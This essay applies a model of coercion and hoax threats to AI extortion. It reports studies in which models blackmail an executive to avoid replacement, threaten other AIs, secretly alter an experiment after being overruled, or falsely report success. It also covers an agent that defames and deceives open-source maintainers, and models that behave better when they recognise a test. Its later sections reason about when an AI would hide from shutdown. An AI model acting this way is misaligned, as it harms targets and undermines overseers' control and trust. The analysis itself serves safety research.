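### Blackmail in tests

*Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, gave 16 language models the job of monitoring a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement. In the main version, the model also had a goal that clashed with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4o did so in 15 percent. When the researchers removed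 both the replacement and the clash of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

The executive in this story had strong reasons to believe the threat, because he knew the affair was real and the message came from the system that read his email. In the earlier model's terms, n was close to zero and L was very high. The experiment tested whether models would make a threat, not whether an anonymous AI could get anyone to believe one.

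*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same test on 22 models, with 100 runs for each condition. The table shows some of its results beside Anthropic's.

| Developer | Model in Anthropic's 2025 test | Blackmail rate | Model in the 2026 test | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
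| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, since GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 91 percent in the later test. Models from all four developers resorted to blackmail in 2025, but by mid-2026 their rates differed sharply. Telling DeepSeek V4 Pro not to jeopardise human safety lowered its rate only to 64 percent. Stronger models have come out since.

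The zero rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But the company had declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests, according to a company passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised them too. Recognition matters because Claude Opus 4, when asked to decide first whether its situation was real, blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

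Some of the improvement is probably real, though. Anthropic trained a model to give good advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, a task very unlike the blackmail scenario. Training on closely matched scenarios with careful reasoning cut misconduct in such tests from 22 to 3 percent, and the advice training cut it by about as much. A model that had only memorised the test should not have improved so much from unrelated training.

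Models also threaten each other. In CaML's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), a model needed a small office task done by another AI, called Atlas, which politely refused. Nobody told the model to apply pressure. Four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, and two Claude models did so in one of 60. Atlas was also a Claude model, which may have affected the comparison. A reader of the study pointed out that some of the threats could be read as helpful warnings, because Atlas was due to be decommissioned if it failed.

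Threats from autonomous AIs may not achieve much. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues told agents to get flawed proposals past an AI reviewer and gave some of them tools to penalize the reviewer or a named person. Instructions to coerce raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 31 points for instructions to deceive. The reviewer could see the penalties take effect, so disbelief is unlikely to explain the weak result.

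### Criminals who use AI

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to help draft ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. Mawson (2026) writes in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the company's September 2026 threat report describes groups of agents that carry out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft with growing autonomy.

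In the 2025 case, a person wanted the money and used the AI as a tool. His victims were in much the same position as any ransomware victim. The AI-voiced call that demanded $10,000 from an American dispatch centre likewise gives no reason to think an AI wanted anything.

Criminal use of AI still affects the hoax ratio, n, because AI makes it easier both to steal data and to falsely claim a theft. If real thefts grow faster than false claims, n falls and each claim of stolen data is more likely to be true.

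### What agents have done unasked

The best-known case of an AI agent pressuring a real person began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent 'MJ Rathbun' Allegedly Published Personalized Accusatory Blog Post* (2026). In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call this an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

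*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes a case that was not quite a coercive threat, because the agent harmed Shambaugh without threatening to do so first. He still took it as a sign that agents already in use might carry out blackmail threats.

How far the agent acted alone is uncertain. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", as reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He said he had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, but he would have had good reason to say this even if he had ordered it.

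A second maintainer came under pressure during a test of AI hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that nobody had told the agent to deceive real people. The known details include no threat.

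According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The tip was not a threat, but police must spend time on false tips as they do on hoax threats. Agents can evidently add to defenders' workload without trying to extort anyone.

Mawson cites a database in Vienna that has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022. The kinds she lists include deleted files, break-ins, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls, but not extortion. None of the incidents involved an AI explicitly threatening a real person to get a concession.

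### How an AI's situation changes the formulas

An AI acting for itself might differ from a human coercer in several ways, nearly all of which weaken a demand made without proof.

| Possible difference | What it changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| It has no known name or record | Weight of its word (L) and chance that conceding helps (q) | Both fall |
| People and other AIs can impersonate it | Hoaxes per real threat (n) and weight of a claim to be that AI (L) | n rises, L falls towards 1 |
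| Discovery may mean shutdown | Strength of the evidence it offers (L) | Falls, unless it faces shutdown anyway |
| No supporters punish it for lies or deaths | Penalty for bluffing (Y) | Falls |
| False threats cost almost nothing | Cost of a hoax (k) and n | k falls, n rises |

Unlike an established ransomware gang, an unknown AI can't point to earlier victims who got what they paid for. In the earlier example of a $2.5 million demand backed by a threat of $100 million in harm, lowering q, the chance that paying a real threatener prevents the harm, from 50 to 10 percent cuts the break-even ratio for an unproven demand from 19 hoaxes per real threat to three.

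Knowing which model wrote the message would be of limited help, because the target would still not know what instructions the model was running under. In *From 8B to Frontier*, DeepSeek V4 Flash blackmailed in 95 percent of runs by default and 10 percent with safety instructions.

**Impersonation.** People already pose as AI agents for fun or attention. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a great deal of human activity passed off as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. A hoaxer can have a language model write his threat, so proof that an AI wrote the message would not show that the AI acted on its own. Agents can also disguise themselves. In one run of the 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 3.6 disguised its message to the executive's wife as an automated security alert.

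The target often doesn't need to know whether the sender is a person or a program. Stolen files, for example, are a threat either way. The sender's identity matters more when the threat depends on it, as when the sender claims to be the agent that already runs the company's payments. The company can then check its own records. The developer of a commercial model may also be able to search its logs for the message, which has no real equivalent for a letter from a stranger. Searching logs works less well for agents such as MJ Rathbun, whose operator rotated between several models, and not at all for a downloaded model running on somebody's own computer.

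Proof can help investigators find any coercer, but an AI may have more to lose from being found, because it could be shut down. Suppose that proving a threat adds 10 percentage points to the risk of discovery. A coercer who would lose the equivalent of $5 million if discovered should offer proof only if it brings in at least $500,000 more. For an AI that would lose the equivalent of $50 million, proof would have to bring in at least $5 million more. Such an AI would more often send unproven demands, which hoaxes damage most.

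The reasoning reverses when an AI is about to be shut down anyway. The models in Anthropic's blackmail scenario were hours or minutes from replacement, so they had little to lose by revealing themselves. Open threats may therefore come mainly from systems that already face shutdown.

An AI that can still hide may have no use for a threat. Lynch and colleagues placed 12 models in a fictional laboratory where the model had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20. The other ten models made no covert changes in 200 runs. The covert changes got the model what it wanted without anyone having to believe or concede anything, whereas a threat would have made the conflict obvious. The absence of threats is therefore poor evidence of safety for defenders.

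In Brown's model of bomb warnings, a group stops bluffing when the penalty for a bluff exceeds the disruption it adds. An AI with no supporters may face no such penalty, in which case no level of outside hoaxes short of certainty would stop it from bluffing. It may also face no political penalty for killing people without warning. In the earlier numerical example, an attacker preferred to warn only if that political penalty exceeded 7, so an AI that faced none would attack without warning.

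Two things could still deter an autonomous AI from bluffing. An AI that expects to make many demands has a reason to protect its credibility, as ETA did. Training might also make a model reluctant to lie even when nobody would punish it. CaML's results suggest that this reluctance can depend heavily on circumstances. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no honest way to report failure. When they had one, Grok did so in none and Gemini in one. A target can't assume that an AI willing to extort is still reluctant to lie.

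If AI lowered the full cost of a hoax from $5,000 to $500, more hoaxers would imitate real threats, and the share of unproven $2.5 million demands that get paid would fall from one in 500 towards one in 5,000. The fall may be smaller in practice, because most of a human hoaxer's cost may be the risk of punishment rather than the effort of writing. But AI can also fake corroboration, as the agent did when it invented several people to press one maintainer. Agreement between strangers online is therefore weaker evidence now than it was.

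Defenders can use the same technology to check claims more cheaply. If hoaxes rose from 199 to 1,999 per real threat while the cost of each check fell from $10,000 to $1,000, the total cost of finding the real demand would stay at $2 million. The extra hoaxes would not hurt a coercer with good proof, but one without proof would still lose about nine-tenths of his leverage.

These changes compound. With 19 hoaxes per real threat and q at 50 percent, the target in the example should pay at most $2.5 million for an unproven demand. With 199 hoaxes and q at 10 percent, it should pay at most $50,000. Evidence with an L of 100 would raise that limit to about $3.3 million, so the AI's prospects depend mainly on what the target can check.

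### Stolen data compared with mass deaths

An AI that has stolen a company's files can prove the theft as easily as a human thief can, but it is no better at proving that it has deleted every copy. It would have most of a ransomware gang's leverage and one of the gang's main weaknesses.

A claim to be able to kill large numbers of people is much harder to check. Technical knowledge used to be evidence that a threat was real, because few hoaxers had any. Suppose that 90 percent of genuine coercers and 1 percent of hoaxers could once write an account that experts found coherent. Such an account would have an L of 90. If AI tools raised the hoaxers' share to 45 percent, L would fall to 2. When the coercer is itself an AI, an expert-sounding account doesn't show that it can carry out the threat, because language models are built to produce that kind of text.

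Better evidence would have to point to something in the world, such as equipment, materials or people helping the AI, and investigators look for the same things. A company threatened with a leak might keep the proof to itself, but the target of a mass-casualty threat would usually be a government, which is also the defender, so giving it proof would alert the defender.

Once alerted, a government can search, protect the people at risk and try to shut the system down. If those measures would prevent a fraction s of the harm, then the most that a concession is worth falls to

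p·q·(1 − s)·H

With proof beyond doubt, q at 50 percent and $100 million at stake, that comes to $50 million if the defenders can do nothing and $10 million if they can prevent 80 percent of the harm. So the AI gains most from proof when the defenders are helpless, and it would have to be confident that they are before revealing anything. This is a reason to doubt that a capable AI would choose extortion, but it doesn't justify dismissing a threat that comes with partial evidence.

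Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that failings such as a willingness to blackmail did not yet pose catastrophic risks, because models were not capable enough. It also admitted that its audits could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action.

### Whether conceding to an AI with copies would end the danger

A concession to one copy of an AI may not bind the others. Suppose ten copies can each carry out the threat, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping the bargain. The chance that all ten keep it is about 60 percent, and with a hundred copies it is below 1 percent.

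Copies of the same model are not really independent, though. They may reason alike, in which case either all of them keep the promise or all of them break it, and q could stay near 95 percent however many there are. This no longer holds if some copies never hear of the agreement, or if people have since retrained them. The target would also have to rely on the AI's own claim about how many copies exist.

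This problem is easy to exaggerate, because a copy of a model is dangerous only if it also has the coercer's aim and means. People have downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 11 million times, according to *From 8B to Frontier*, and those copies share no plan or stolen files. However, Anthropic has reported experiments suggesting that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto devices such as smart ovens. Small models are not the most likely source of a catastrophe, but the finding makes it harder to assume that switching off one machine would end the threat.

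Copies also make the threat more credible, since one could act after another had been shut down. If they raise p from 50 to 80 percent but lower q from 50 to 10 percent, the chance that a concession prevents harm, p·q, falls from 25 to 8 percent. The target then has less reason to concede, even though the threat is more credible.

What the AI demands matters as much as how many copies it has. An AI that demands to stay in operation can threaten again after its demand is met, whereas a thief who wants money may leave once he has it. In the blackmail test, an executive who cancelled the replacement would have left the AI with access to his email. Agreeing might give him time, but the danger would end only if he used that time to remove the AI's access.

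### Whether news of AI misconduct makes threats more believable

A few years ago, a target could have dismissed a message from a self-directed AI as science fiction. By September 2026, agents were in the news for hacking without human supervision (PBS News, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, 2026). Somebody who has read such stories has more reason to think that an AI might do harm nobody asked for. Anthropic reviewed attacks that its models made on real systems during hacking exercises. It found that one model still attacked when researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the situation was real.

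Sceptics reply that the headlines mislead. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that "rogue" attributes human motives to software and obscures more important issues, though it takes the incidents seriously. Anthropic's review gives the sceptics some support, since its models never strayed from their assigned exercises or tried to hide what they had done. An agent that pursues its assigned task too far is dangerous, but its behaviour is weak evidence that another agent has formed its own demands and is writing to strangers about them.

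News of a real threat also prompts impostors to make false ones, as happened after the anthrax letters of 2001. Publicity therefore helps a genuine AI coercer only if it raises the target's estimate of real threats by a larger factor than its estimate of false ones. Suppose a target believes that one in 200 threats made in the name of an AI is real. If the news persuades it that real threats are five times as common as it thought, and false ones triple, the chance that a given threat is real rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 percent. If false threats increase tenfold instead, the chance falls to 0.25 percent.

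The second outcome seems more likely for a demand without proof. An impostor can respond to a headline the same afternoon, but it doesn't give any AI a new capability. Stories may influence models more slowly, since models learn from text. In one experiment, Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about its principles and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. But such a change requires a new round of deliberate training.

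The believers have a better case when the demand comes with evidence. A company that finds its own files in the message and its agent's account in the logs might once have wasted a day looking for a human culprit. Now that it has read the news, it may cut off the agent's access first.
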